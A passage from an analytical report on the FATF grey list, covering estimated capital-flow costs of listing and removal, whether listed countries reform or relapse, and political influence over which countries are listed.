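Lagarda and Verastegui tested whether inflows change when the FATF publishes its decision. They fitted one straight line to inflows before the listing and another to inflows from the listing onwards, using up to four quarters on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the listing date. The second line started lower by about 1.4 percentage points of GDP for capital inflows (equivalent to a fall from 8% of GDP to 6.6%), 1.3 for bank inflows and 1.2 for currency inflows. The currency result was only weakly significant.

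They then checked whether FATF meetings happened to fall at bad times of the year. They randomly moved the listing dates to other quarters in which the FATF had published its lists, and repeated this 500 times. The false dates produced gaps close to zero, and the real gaps were far larger than almost all of these. The time of year alone is therefore unlikely to explain the real gaps, although the test can't rule out that a particular country had a separate crisis when it was listed.

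After grey-listing, capital inflows fell by an average of 2.5% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and 1.2% in advanced economies, though the estimate for advanced economies was too imprecise to rule out zero. The falls were also larger in countries that traded more or had fewer restrictions on capital. This is consistent with the damage coming through foreign banks and investors, since a country that uses them less has less to lose.

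### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the disagreement is about when the cost begins. South Africa's poor evaluation became public in October 2021, 16 months before its listing, so banks had time to react. If inflows fell from 10% of GDP to 9% after an evaluation and to 8% after the listing, a researcher who looked only at the listing date would find a loss of one percentage point, while one who started before the evaluation would find two. It's debatable whether the first point is a cost of listing, because the evaluation also gave investors new information about the country. Lagarda and Verastegui found slightly larger falls in capital and bank inflows when they measured from the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, so some of the reaction seems to come before the listing.

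The FATF also lists countries because they have weak institutions, which may put off investors regardless of any list. All the recent studies compare a country with itself at other times, which controls for weaknesses that do not change but not for a crisis that coincides with the listing. Greece, which is in some of Kida and Paetzold's regressions, joined the list in February 2010, when investors were already abandoning Greek debt for reasons unrelated to money laundering.

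Greece was one of 23 countries listed that month, according to Kida and Paetzold's table of listing dates. A shock to emerging markets in early 2010 could therefore look like an effect of the list. Kida and Paetzold allowed for differences between years and controlled for global conditions such as interest rates. Lagarda and Verastegui's average estimates also allowed for differences between quarters, so they compared listed countries with others in the same quarter. This may explain some of the gap between the two results, though nobody has tested it directly.

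Differences in the countries covered explain less of the gap. Even for emerging and developing economies alone, Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate is a third of the IMF figure. A shorter period doesn't close the gap either, since Kida and Paetzold's lowest estimate, 4.8%, is nearly twice the highest 2026 estimate.

Annual data can hide the effect altogether. If the FATF lists a country in October and inflows fall by 2% of GDP in the last quarter, the fall is only 0.5% of GDP for the year. Ordinary year-to-year changes in investment could easily be larger. This may be one reason Balakina and her co-authors found no effect on inflows.

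The studies also differ in what they count as a grey-listing. Kudrle studied the list of 2000, whose members had not agreed to any action plan, while Morse studied the later process. Kida and Paetzold combine the two, as do Lagarda and Verastegui. The difference matters because a bank may well react differently to a country that the FATF calls non-cooperative than to one that has promised to reform.

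The evidence favours a real but moderate cost. The 2026 estimates rest on more listed countries than the IMF's did, several methods give similar results, and most of the studies that found no effect used cruder data. But the null result from Case-Ruchala and Nance is harder to dismiss because they used Morse's own model. Listings are also rare. When Lagarda and Verastegui left out countries that the FATF had listed more than once, they had only 25 usable listings for capital inflows and 13 for bank inflows. The estimated falls in inflows remained but were somewhat smaller and less certain.

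### The cost in dollars

Both sets of estimates are percentages of quarterly GDP. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion produces about $25 billion a quarter, so 1% of quarterly GDP is $250 million. The estimates then work out as follows:

| Estimate | Fall, % of quarterly GDP | Fall per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, main result | 7.6 | $1.9 billion |
| Kida and Paetzold, shortest period | 4.8 | $1.2 billion |
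| Lagarda and Verastegui, capital inflows around listing | 2.3–2.6 | $570–640 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, bank inflows around listing | 1.8–2.1 | $440–530 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop at the listing date | 1.2–1.4 | $300–350 million |

Applying the 7.6% to annual rather than quarterly GDP would overstate the country's loss in a quarter by a factor of four, giving $7.6 billion instead of $1.9 billion. The country would lose $7.6 billion only if inflows stayed $1.9 billion a quarter lower for a whole year.

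Lagarda and Verastegui also publish annual figures, including a total impact of about 1% of annual GDP, which can make readers underestimate the effect of a full year on the list. They multiply each quarterly estimate by the share of the sample's GDP that fell in quarters when a country was on the list. For capital flows that share is about 23%, so a fall of 2.3% of quarterly GDP becomes 0.5% of annual GDP. The annual figure is therefore an average over years on and off the list. A country that spent the whole year on the list would lose inflows worth 2.3% of its annual GDP if the quarterly effect persisted.

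It is unclear whether the effect persists. The six countries that left the list in 2026 had been on it for an average of about 31 months, or ten quarters. If the effect lasted that long at $570 million a quarter, it would total $5.7 billion. But the estimates cover the quarters around the listing date, and Kida and Paetzold found that inflows tended to recover after the initial drop. They suggest investors overreact at first because they don't know how others will behave.

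The two studies disagree about how listing affects capital outflows. In a simple comparison of the quarters around listing, Kida and Paetzold found that outflows rose a few quarters beforehand, then fell by about 3% of GDP at listing. Inflows fell by a little over 6% at the same time, for a net loss of about 3%. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell less but outflows rose, for a net loss of 2–3% at listing. The two studies are therefore closer on the net loss than on inflows. For the country in the example, that loss is roughly $500–800 million a quarter. However, Kida and Paetzold's comparison lacks most of the controls in their main analysis, so the agreement may be partly luck.

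The fall in inflows doesn't measure the country's lost income, because most of this money would have been loans that the country had to repay or investments whose profits went abroad. If companies replaced $570 million of foreign loans with domestic loans at an interest rate two percentage points higher, they would pay an extra $11.4 million a year in interest. The loss is larger if they can't find another lender and have to cancel a profitable factory, or if an exporter loses a customer because payments take too long. None of these studies measures that loss.

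They also don't separate honest money from criminal money. Lagarda and Verastegui conclude that lawful businesses must bear a real share of the cost, because the flows they measured are the main channels for ordinary trade and investment. The coffee exporter in Nairobi may face slower payments and higher fees, although he has no influence over how many launderers Kenya convicts.

### What happens after removal

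Inflows recover only partly when the FATF removes a country from the list. Lagarda and Verastegui used the same method as for listing and found that capital inflows rose by about 0.9% of quarterly GDP at removal, compared with a fall of 1.4% at listing. The example country loses about $360 million a quarter when it joins the list and regains about $210 million a quarter when it leaves. Across their measures, the recovery was roughly 40–70% of the fall.

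Banks have good reasons to respond slowly when a country leaves the grey list. A correspondent bank that has closed an account must repeat its checks before opening a new one, and it may not want to take back a customer that brought in little profit. After the October 2026 removals, the National Law Review advised American banks to reassess their customers' risk instead of lowering it automatically, and to record their reasons for keeping a rating high. Banks in the EU must also continue enhanced checks until the EU removes the country from its own list.

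The recovery figure has large margins of error, especially for bank inflows. It also covers only a short period around the removal date, so it misses any recovery that happened while the country was still on the list or more than a year after it left. A country may therefore eventually regain more than 70%. But the FATF can't speed this up by itself, because the banks closed the accounts without its orders and it can't order them to open new ones.

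## Do listed countries change their laws, and does money laundering fall?

Listed countries usually pass the laws the FATF asks for, and they pass them much sooner than other countries do. Police, courts and banks change less, which may be why more than half of the countries that left the list by the end of 2018 have since returned to it. Nobody knows whether money laundering has fallen, because there is no good way to measure it.

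### New laws

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost al-Qaeda between $300,000 and $500,000. Most of the money reached the hijackers through ordinary bank transfers, and no bank reported any of the transfers as suspicious. At the time, fewer than ten countries had a law against financing terrorism. Julia Morse said in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center that about 20 countries had what she considers a strong law by 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later.

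Morse credits much of this jump to the FATF's list, which first appeared in its present form in February 2010. She made this argument in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and extended it in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She compares how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt a strong law. In 2009, about 20% of the countries the FATF never listed already had one, but none of those it later listed did. Almost all the listed countries adopted one within 60 months of being listed, while an unlisted country had about a 25% chance of doing so in the same period.

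Morse also says that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt such a law. This fits the figures of 100% and 25%, which differ only fourfold, if the eight is a ratio of monthly rates. A country with a 25% chance of adopting the law over 60 months has a chance of about 0.5% in any one month. Eight times that is nearly 4% a month, or about 90% over 60 months.

The FATF listed the countries with the worst gaps in their rules, and the lack of a law against financing terrorism is one of the core gaps that can put a country under review. A listed country without such a law was therefore unlikely to leave the list until it passed one, while an unlisted country with the same gap could wait. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to pass theirs than many listed countries did. So the test shows that governments do what the FATF requires for removal, but it is weaker evidence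 that listing makes them take money laundering more seriously in general.

The effect of publishing the list is also hard to separate from that of the deadlines and progress reports that come with being listed. These might speed up law-making even if the FATF kept the list secret. But the comparison may understate the FATF's influence, because some unlisted countries pass laws to try to avoid being listed, as South Africa did in 2022.

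### Why governments respond

Morse thinks listed countries change their laws because listing hurts their banks financially. Foreign payments become slower and more expensive, so the banks press their own government for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were important advocates of reform. Morse also found that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest.

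This explanation seems to depend on listing doing real financial damage, which Case-Ruchala and Nance dispute in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020). But they did not retest Morse's result on laws, and that result can hold even if they are right about the damage, because a government acts on the loss it expects. The threat of economic harm can also work through domestic politics if enough people believe it. According to *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), some businesses and civil society groups have used the threat to press governments to comply, and governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws.

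Other scholars put more weight on reputation. Beth Simmons, whose work Case-Ruchala and Nance summarise, argued in 2001 that the United States was unwilling to pay to enforce the rules abroad and relied instead on peer pressure to embarrass governments. In *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (2019), she and Judith Kelley argue that public ratings influence governments mainly through repeated comparison, which makes them worry about how they look beside others. Türkiye fits this account fairly well. It changed its law on terrorist financing only after the other FATF members threatened to suspend it.

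Countries with more cross-border banking moved faster, which embarrassment does not easily explain unless their officials also care more about foreign opinion. Officials are probably moved by both embarrassment and fear for their banks. The two motives would be hard to tell apart in many countries, because a finance minister who fears for the country's banks will also dislike seeing it on a list with Yemen and Syria.

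### Enforcement

A law against money laundering does little unless it is applied. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's requirement to criminalize money laundering. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to check their customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. Leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities.

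The FATF's own ratings show a similar gap between rules and results. In a 2022 report, it said that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Its ratings of results are much worse, especially in the least developed countries, where evaluators rated 84% of outcomes low.

Better laws may make little difference to some crimes. In Thailand, fraudsters could move stolen money out of the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realise what had happened, according to figures the FATF's president gave in October 2026, as reported in The Tribune. To stop these payments, banks need software and staff that can spot the fraud before the victim reports it, and a law requiring these doesn't ensure that banks have them.

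A low rating may also reflect problems that the officials in charge of money laundering can't fix. Federici's *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* examines the reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argues that evaluators treat weaknesses in a country's institutions as background when they actually cause poor results. Courts are one example, because a finance ministry can hire investigators to satisfy an action plan but can't tell judges how to rule. *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* reports that investigations and prosecutions in Nigeria have not produced a matching number of convictions, and that judgments in similar cases are inconsistent.

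Experts still disagree about how to judge whether enforcement is effective, according to Morse, who credits the FATF with being one of the first international organisations to ask whether laws work and not just whether they exist. The FATF has recently paid more attention to how much criminal property a country freezes and recovers, which is easier to count than the laundering that the country prevents.

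### Reform for show, and relapse

A government may do just enough to get off the list, because passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and easier for outsiders to check. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro, 2024) calls this a "stigma paradox". Listing is supposed to shame a country into reform, but some countries comply superficially, just to be removed. The political scientist Jason Sharman gave a reason to expect this in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), arguing that developing countries adopted these rules largely because of coercion, competition and imitation. A government that adopts a rule for these reasons has little incentive to spend money enforcing it.

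If reforms were often superficial, one would expect many countries to return to the list, and many have. Lagarda and Verastegui give the dates on which the FATF listed and removed each country up to 2025. By a count from their table, 52 countries that the FATF had listed in 2008 or later had left by the end of 2018. Of these, 25 were back on the list at some point by early 2025, and five more have returned since, which makes 30 out of 52. (The count leaves out Sudan's second listing, which looks like a confusion with South Sudan. The table also omits some listings, so the numbers are approximate.)

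All four countries that the FATF added to the grey list in 2026 had been on it before:

| Country | Left the list | Returned | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | February 2015 | February 2026 | 11.0 |
| Papua New Guinea | June 2016 | February 2026 | 9.7 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | February 2018 | June 2026 | 8.3 |
| Iraq | June 2018 | June 2026 | 8.0 |

These gaps are close to the ten years that a round of evaluations used to take. The FATF probably relisted the countries when it did because evaluators had just looked at them closely again, and the countries' enforcement may have been weak for years by then.

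Iraq first joined the list in October 2013. Its next evaluation report came in November 2024, and the FATF relisted it 19 months later. Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* describes the new action plan, which is mostly about enforcing laws. Iraq must penalise companies that break the rules, find informal money transfer businesses, investigate and prosecute more cases, and get more reports of suspicious transactions from high-risk industries. The plan also calls for some new rules, such as a legal framework for companies that deal in virtual assets. Iraq had made some progress since the evaluation, such as controlling who may enter the market and reducing risks in real estate.

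Iraq therefore seems to have returned to the list because it enforced its laws poorly, not because it repealed them. The FATF's evaluations now place more weight on effectiveness than they did when Iraq was first listed, so a country could leave the list and fail its next evaluation without its enforcement getting worse. Some of the 30 returns must be due to stricter tests, but nobody has worked out how many. Removal from the list in the 2010s was poor evidence that a country's enforcement would satisfy evaluators a decade later.

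A second listing can be shorter than the first. Algeria spent 52 months on the list from 2011 and 20 months from 2024, while Namibia spent 44 months on its first listing and 28 on its second. Both completed their latest plans within the agreed time, according to the FATF (2026). Governments may learn how the process works, or they may start the second time with most of the laws already in place.

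### When reform is worth the cost

A simple inequality explains much of this. Let L be the loss that a government expects from each further quarter on the list, T the number of quarters by which reform would shorten its stay, and C the cost of the reform, including the political cost of upsetting powerful people. The government has reason to comply when

L × T > C

Suppose that a government expects to lose $5 million a quarter and that reform would shorten its stay by ten quarters. It should be willing to spend up to $50 million. It will carry out a plan that costs $40 million, but not one that costs $60 million unless the expected loss rises above $6 million a quarter. (L here is lost national income, which is much smaller than the fall in capital inflows.)

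The inequality fits Morse's finding that countries with more cross-border banking comply sooner, since they have more to lose each quarter. It may also explain why listing has so little effect on North Korea, whose banks have hardly any foreign business left to lose.

Inflows recover only partly when a country leaves the list, so a government may have more reason to avoid listing than to seek removal. If removal restores 60% of the loss, leaving ten quarters earlier is worth $30 million to the government in the example. It therefore won't pay $40 million to leave, even though it would have paid that much to stay off the list. The FATF's threat to list a country may do more good during the observation year than the listing does afterwards.

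So far the example treats reform as a single package, but a government can choose how much of it to do. Suppose that the FATF's visitors can't always tell lasting enforcement from a short burst of investigations before they arrive. With invented costs and chances of removal, and $50 million at stake, the choices might look like this:

| What the government does | Cost | Chance of removal | Expected saving | Net gain |
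|---|---|---|---|---|
| New laws only | $2 million | 10% | $5 million | $3 million |
| New laws and a burst of investigations | $15 million | 60% | $30 million | $15 million |
| New laws and lasting enforcement | $40 million | 100% | $50 million | $10 million |

The government passes the laws first because they save $2.50 for every dollar spent, and because police can't charge anyone with a crime that isn't in the law. The burst of investigations costs another $13 million and saves another $25 million. Moving from that burst to lasting enforcement costs $25 million more but saves only $20 million more, so the government stops short of it. Lasting enforcement would still save more than it costs if it were the only way off the list.

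The choice changes if the government looks further ahead. Suppose lasting enforcement would also avoid a 50% chance of returning to the list eight years later and losing another $50 million. Avoiding that risk is worth up to $25 million today, enough to make the last step worth its cost. But few ministers expect to be in office by then, and their successors would bear the loss.

The FATF can also change the government's choice by making a burst of investigations less likely to satisfy its visitors. If the burst had only a 20% chance of success, it would save $10 million on average and cost $15 million, so the government would do better with lasting enforcement, as long as that cost less than $50 million. A poor country that would have to spend $70 million rebuilding its courts and police would pass the laws and stay on the list. Stricter tests therefore help most with governments that can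 afford to enforce their laws but choose not to.

Some governments also want the reforms for their own purposes, which lowers C. A study described in Chicago Policy Review's *Mutual Interests* attributes Myanmar's earlier compliance to domestic policy goals rather than foreign condemnation. Such reforms can end when the goals change or the government falls. Myanmar left the grey list in June 2016 but returned less than four years later and is now on the black list.

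### Is there less crime?

Launderers hide what they do, so every measure of laundering is indirect. If police bring 100 laundering cases one year and 150 the next, the increase could come from more laundering or better policing. Victim reports have the same problem. The FATF's president says about 70% of scam victims don't report the crime. If the share who do rose from 30% to 60%, recorded scams would double even if the number of victims stayed the same.

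Global estimates of money laundering are too rough to show a trend. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite a World Economic Forum coalition's estimate that crime produces $3.6 trillion a year and that criminals launder $2.7 trillion of it. A 5% fall in laundering would be $135 billion, which is probably far less than the error in the estimate. The fee that launderers charge might be a better guide, since it should rise if their work becomes riskier, but nobody systematically records these fees.

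Studies of capital flows don't show whether laundering falls either, because they count lawful and criminal money together. Lagarda and Verastegui also can't see whether some of the money moved to informal transfer businesses or virtual assets. The pressure to finish an action plan may even encourage such a move. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, which uses Nigeria as its main case, argues that this pressure can raise banks' compliance costs and lead them to drop customers. People who lose their accounts are likely to use more cash, which is harder for police to trace.

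Terrorism is easier to study because attacks are public. Morse reports that countries that adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing go on to have fewer and less deadly attacks, but she calls this a correlation, not proof of causation. A government worried about terrorism may also hire more police in the year it passes the law. Financial controls may not have a large effect, because attacks need little money. Even the attacks of 2001, which were expensive compared with other terrorist attacks, cost less than a house in some cities. Al Jarani also argues that the controls work poorly against terrorists who fund themselves or use hawala, an informal money transfer system based on trust between brokers.

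In the best-known case against the whole regime, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend about $300 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

The $3 trillion figure is no more reliable than other global estimates, but Pol's conclusion about recovery doesn't depend on it much. If the true figure were only $300 billion, authorities would still recover just 1%. A better objection is that recovery is the wrong test, because it leaves out the crime that controls deter. A burglar alarm that catches nobody may still be worth having if burglars avoid the house. If criminals would make $3.3 trillion a year without the controls and $3 trillion with them, the controls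 would prevent $300 billion of crime. That is a hundred times what the authorities recover, and none of it would appear in Pol's calculation.

But that reply shows only that the controls could be worthwhile, because nobody has measured how much crime they deter. If $1 of criminal proceeds does $1 of harm, the controls would have to prevent about $300 billion of crime a year to justify what businesses spend on them. On Pol's figures, that means reducing criminal proceeds by about 9%. Some crimes do far more harm per dollar of proceeds, and for those a smaller reduction would be enough.

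## Which countries are listed, and which are spared?

The grey list consists mostly of poorer countries, and none of the 18 now on it is a member of the FATF. Much of this pattern would exist even without politics, because poorer countries' governments tend to get low ratings. But members can help their allies or hurt their rivals when they nominate countries for review and when the plenary decides which to list. The scoring rules also let a rich country keep a very large gap in its controls without being listed, as the United States has done.

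### The list by income and membership

The World Bank sorts economies into four income groups. The table below uses the classifications reproduced in ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), corrected for the six changes announced in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). One of those changes moved Vietnam up a group.

| Income group | Economies | On the grey list | Share |
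|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 3: South Sudan, Syria, Yemen | 13% |
| Lower-middle | 46 | 9: Angola, Bolivia, Cameroon, Haiti, Kenya, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea | 20% |
| Upper-middle | 59 | 3: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq, Vietnam | 5% |
| High | 87 | 2: British Virgin Islands, Kuwait | 2% |

Economies in the two poorer income groups are about five times as likely to be on the list as those in the two richer ones (17% compared with 3.4%). Venezuela, the eighteenth name on the list, is not assigned to an income group.

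No FATF member is on the list today, but this is weak evidence that membership protects a country, because income explains a good deal of it. Of the 38 member countries and territories, 29 are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and only India is lower-middle-income. If the FATF listed members at the same rate as non-members in the same income group, we would expect about one or two members on the list (1.0 from the high-income group, 0.5 from the upper-middle and 0.2 from the lower-middle). With an expected number that small, there would be nearly a one in five chance of finding none.

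The FATF has also listed members before. Greece was listed in 2010. Türkiye and South Africa, both upper-middle-income countries in the G20, each spent 32 months on the list, Türkiye from October 2021 to June 2024 and South Africa from February 2023 to October 2025. Having a powerful patron does not always protect a jurisdiction either. The British Virgin Islands, a British territory, stayed on the list in October 2026 at a plenary with a British president.

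### Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates

Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. It was listed because the United States and several European governments nominated it early in 2018, not because of a new evaluation. They cited its failure to act against the financing of terrorism. According to press reports at the time, China and Saudi Arabia objected and then gave way, which left Türkiye as the only objector. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts.

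Pakistan would probably have been listed within a year or two even without pressure from its rivals. When evaluators reported on it in 2019, they rated it low on ten of the 11 outcomes, and six are enough for a referral. Its listing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that politics decides who is listed. Pakistan's rivals may still have got it listed sooner and may have made it harder to leave, since the FATF gave it a second action plan in 2021 when it had nearly finished the first.

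The United Arab Emirates had far more money than Pakistan, and more allies. It is represented in the FATF only through the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is a member. The FATF still listed it in March 2022, then removed it in February 2024, after 23 months, less than half of Pakistan's time on the list. The Emirates' allies may have helped, but a rich government can also hire investigators and buy software much faster than Pakistan can, so the difference in time doesn't show which mattered more.

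The evidence of bargaining is better for the European Union's separate list, from which the European Commission removed the Emirates only in 2025. According to Newsbeast's *Στη λίστα με τις χώρες που ενέχουν υψηλό κίνδυνο για ξέπλυμα χρήματος*, a Greek news report, the European Parliament had blocked an earlier attempt to remove them. The Emirates then promised in writing to work more closely with Europol, the EU's police agency, and members of the Parliament went to check the assurances. Rasmus Andresen, a German Green member, still called the commitments superficial and warned that a trade agreement could let dirty money back in.

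### Russia and Myanmar

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but has never put Russia on either of its current lists. Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, was good enough to avoid a referral. Ukraine has since asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, and any member could nominate Russia because of a specific risk. But the plenary would have to agree by consensus, and its members include China and India, which have both continued to trade heavily with Russia.

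The EU doesn't need their agreement. Crowell & Moring's *EU Amendments To List Of High-Risk AML/CTF Countries* (2026) explains that the EU added Russia to its own list with effect from 29 January 2026, so European banks must now apply enhanced due diligence to Russian business. Newsbeast reported that the Commission had left Russia out of its 2025 update despite calls from members of the Parliament, perhaps to avoid upsetting countries friendly to Moscow. The EU is also arming Ukraine, so its decision doesn't prove that a neutral body would have listed Russia, but it does suggest that whether a country is listed depends heavily on who has to agree.

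Reuters reported on 30 October 2026, the last day of the plenary, that Japan was pushing the FATF to take Myanmar off the black list to make business there easier. The article, *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), relies on a senior Japanese official and a second unnamed person, who said that at least one other large Asian country wanted the same. Many Japanese companies had stayed in Myanmar after the 2021 coup.

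The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports in *日本财政部否认推动将缅甸移出反洗钱黑名单* that Japan's finance ministry denied the story that it was pushing to remove Myanmar from the anti-money-laundering blacklist. The ministry said Japan wanted Myanmar to improve its controls. One of the story's two sources stood by his account, and Reuters could not reach the other. A spokesman for Myanmar's government claimed that the United States, China, Japan, India, South Korea and Indonesia all recognised its efforts, which is a weaker claim than that they had asked for its removal.

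If Japan did lobby, it failed. The plenary kept Myanmar on the black list and strengthened its warning about scam operations. The consensus rule favours the status quo, which helps Russia stay off the list and makes it harder for Myanmar to get off it. A few determined allies can keep a country from being listed, but once it is listed, they have to persuade nearly every other member to remove it.

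### The United States and its company records

Before the FATF finished its latest evaluation of the United States, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the FATF would ever grey-list the country. The FATF (2026) published the evaluation on 1 December 2026 and has not grey-listed the United States so far.

The United States did well overall. According to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), evaluators rated it high or substantial on nine of the 11 outcomes and compliant or largely compliant on 30 of the 40 Recommendations. American authorities won 6,441 money-laundering convictions between 2021 and 2025 and recovered more than $18 billion in criminal assets. They also made TD Bank pay about $3.1 billion in penalties after it processed over $400 million for a laundering network without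 reporting it in time.

Company ownership is the main exception. A launderer can hide behind a company if the authorities don't know its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Pycraft (2026), in *FATF US evaluation 2026*, an opinion piece that quotes the evaluation at length, notes that evaluators rated the United States low on preventing this, as they had in 2016. They also rated it low on supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents still have no comprehensive anti-laundering duties.

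The United States began to fix the ownership problem and then largely reversed the fix. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024. FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) records that the country was raised that year from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24, which covers company ownership. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting. The exemption covered more than 99% of the entities previously required to report, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2026), which summarises a report by Congress's auditors. The auditors urged the Treasury to look for other ways to close the gap, but the Treasury disagreed.

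FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026). American companies had filed about 15 million reports by then. The evaluators estimated that some 11,667 foreign companies a year would still have to report, whereas the original rule was meant to cover 32 million companies. They lowered the rating on Recommendation 24 to partially compliant. (The FATF had also made that recommendation stricter in 2022, which may account for part of the drop.)

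Even with a gap this large, the United States was far from being referred, so nobody had to intervene to protect it. It fell short on ten of the 40 Recommendations, where the threshold is 20, and on two of the 11 outcomes, where the threshold is nine. The thresholds are based on the number of weaknesses, regardless of how much each one matters, so a low rating on company ownership counts the same in the United States as in Nauru. But a launderer who needs an anonymous company needs only one country that will supply it, and an American company attracts less suspicion than most.

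FATF members wrote those thresholds. They may not have intended to protect themselves, but a rule that weighted each weakness by the harm it could do abroad would put far more pressure on large financial centres.

The United States instead goes into enhanced follow-up, the stricter of the FATF's two forms of routine monitoring. It must report back and, within three years, make reforms that include ending the exemption for Americans. The Treasury has shown little sign of embarrassment, and in November it announced that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system.

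Canada's result was less controversial. Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) reports that some experts had thought Canada might be grey-listed after enforcement actions against its large banks. But evaluators gave it no low ratings for effectiveness and rated it partially compliant on four Recommendations, well short of the threshold for listing.

### People who did nothing wrong

Listing also hurts people who have no say over their government's controls. A nurse in London might send $200 a month to her mother in Nepal through a money transfer company, which needs a bank at each end. If the listing makes those banks more expensive to use and the fee rises from 5% to 8%, her mother gets $72 a year less. If a bank drops the company, the nurse may have to send cash with someone travelling home, which is riskier for her and leaves the police with no record.

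Charities have a similar problem. A charity that pays for a clinic in Yemen sends money to a country at war, often to small local suppliers, and earns its bank very little. The bank can check every payment to satisfy its supervisor, or it can close the account. When a small bank in a listed country loses its last correspondent, its customers can lose access to foreign payments even if they are all honest.

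Nobody has measured well how much of this harm comes from the list. Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a fall in payments to listed countries, which suggests some harm because remittances and donations travel in that direction, but their data don't separate these from payments for trade. Several countries on the list, such as Syria and Venezuela, have also been under sanctions, which deter banks much more than a grey-listing does. The harm can also outlast the listing. Minfin's *FATF исключила Монако и еще три страны из серого списка* (2026) points out that Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco were still on the EU's list after the FATF had removed them from its own.

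The FATF replies that it doesn't ask for most of this. It tells banks not to drop whole classes of customers, and it wants aid and remittances to keep flowing even to Myanmar. In 2023 it rewrote its recommendation on charities to say that controls should be proportionate to the risk. This guidance is sensible, but it does little to change a bank's incentives, because a bank that keeps a risky charity as a customer earns a small fee and may face a large fine if something goes wrong.

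The FATF has also replied by changing which countries it lists, and now gives priority to its own members, rich countries and countries with larger financial sectors. Six of the 18 countries on the grey list (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) were among the UN's least developed countries when the FATF listed them. Under the new criteria, it would normally not list such countries, so the change could make a large difference, but only to future listings.

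The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) lists tailored assessments for low-capacity countries among the October plenary's decisions. These assessments could make reform more achievable. For example, a government with 20 trained investigators could assign them to the largest laundering cases instead of spreading them over dozens of minor requirements. But a bank that checks only whether a country is listed won't treat it any better for having had a tailored assessment.

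Poor countries have also gained a little more voice at the FATF. Kenya, Jamaica and Nigeria have attended its meetings as guests (FATF 2025). Nigeria left the grey list in October 2025, at the first plenary it attended, but it had already completed its action plan. Kenya had been a guest for longer and is still listed.

### Political protection or weak capacity?

Weak state capacity explains most of the list. Nearly all of the poorest countries have ratings bad enough to qualify them for review. Haiti's government doesn't control much of its capital city, and Yemen has been divided by war for over a decade, so either could fail an evaluation without any political hostility from FATF members. Rich countries and FATF members have also been listed when their ratings were poor.

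Politics probably matters more where the FATF has discretion. The plenary can act on a nomination, as it did with Pakistan, or decline to act, as it has with Russia. Its discussions are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn who objected or why. But the ratings are public, so researchers could test for political protection by finding the countries whose ratings qualified them for review but which the FATF never listed.

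Suppose 40 countries qualified for listing, and half of them had a close ally among the FATF's members. If the FATF listed 15 of the 20 without an ally and only 8 of those with one, political protection would be a likely explanation, as long as the two groups had similar ratings and similarly sized financial sectors. If it listed 12 in each group, the allies would seem to have made no difference. A researcher would also need to allow for countries that avoided listing by reforming during their observation year.

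That test would miss any favouritism in the ratings themselves. Evaluators come from other governments, and may be reluctant to give a powerful country a low mark. To check for this, one could compare the ratings with something evaluators don't control, such as field experiments in which researchers pose as suspicious customers. Banks in wealthy countries did badly in the experiments that Nershi describes. If wealthy countries consistently get better ratings than their banks' behaviour would predict, leniency would explain part of their apparent capacity. The comparison would have to use the ratings for customer checks, since a country can be bad at those and good at catching launderers.

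Members now have priority for review, so the current round of evaluations offers another test of whether ratings have been driving the FATF's decisions. If they have, members with poor enough ratings should start to appear on the grey list over the next few years. If several qualify and none is listed, weak capacity could not explain their absence.

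## What happens when a Basel Committee member falls short of the bank capital standard?

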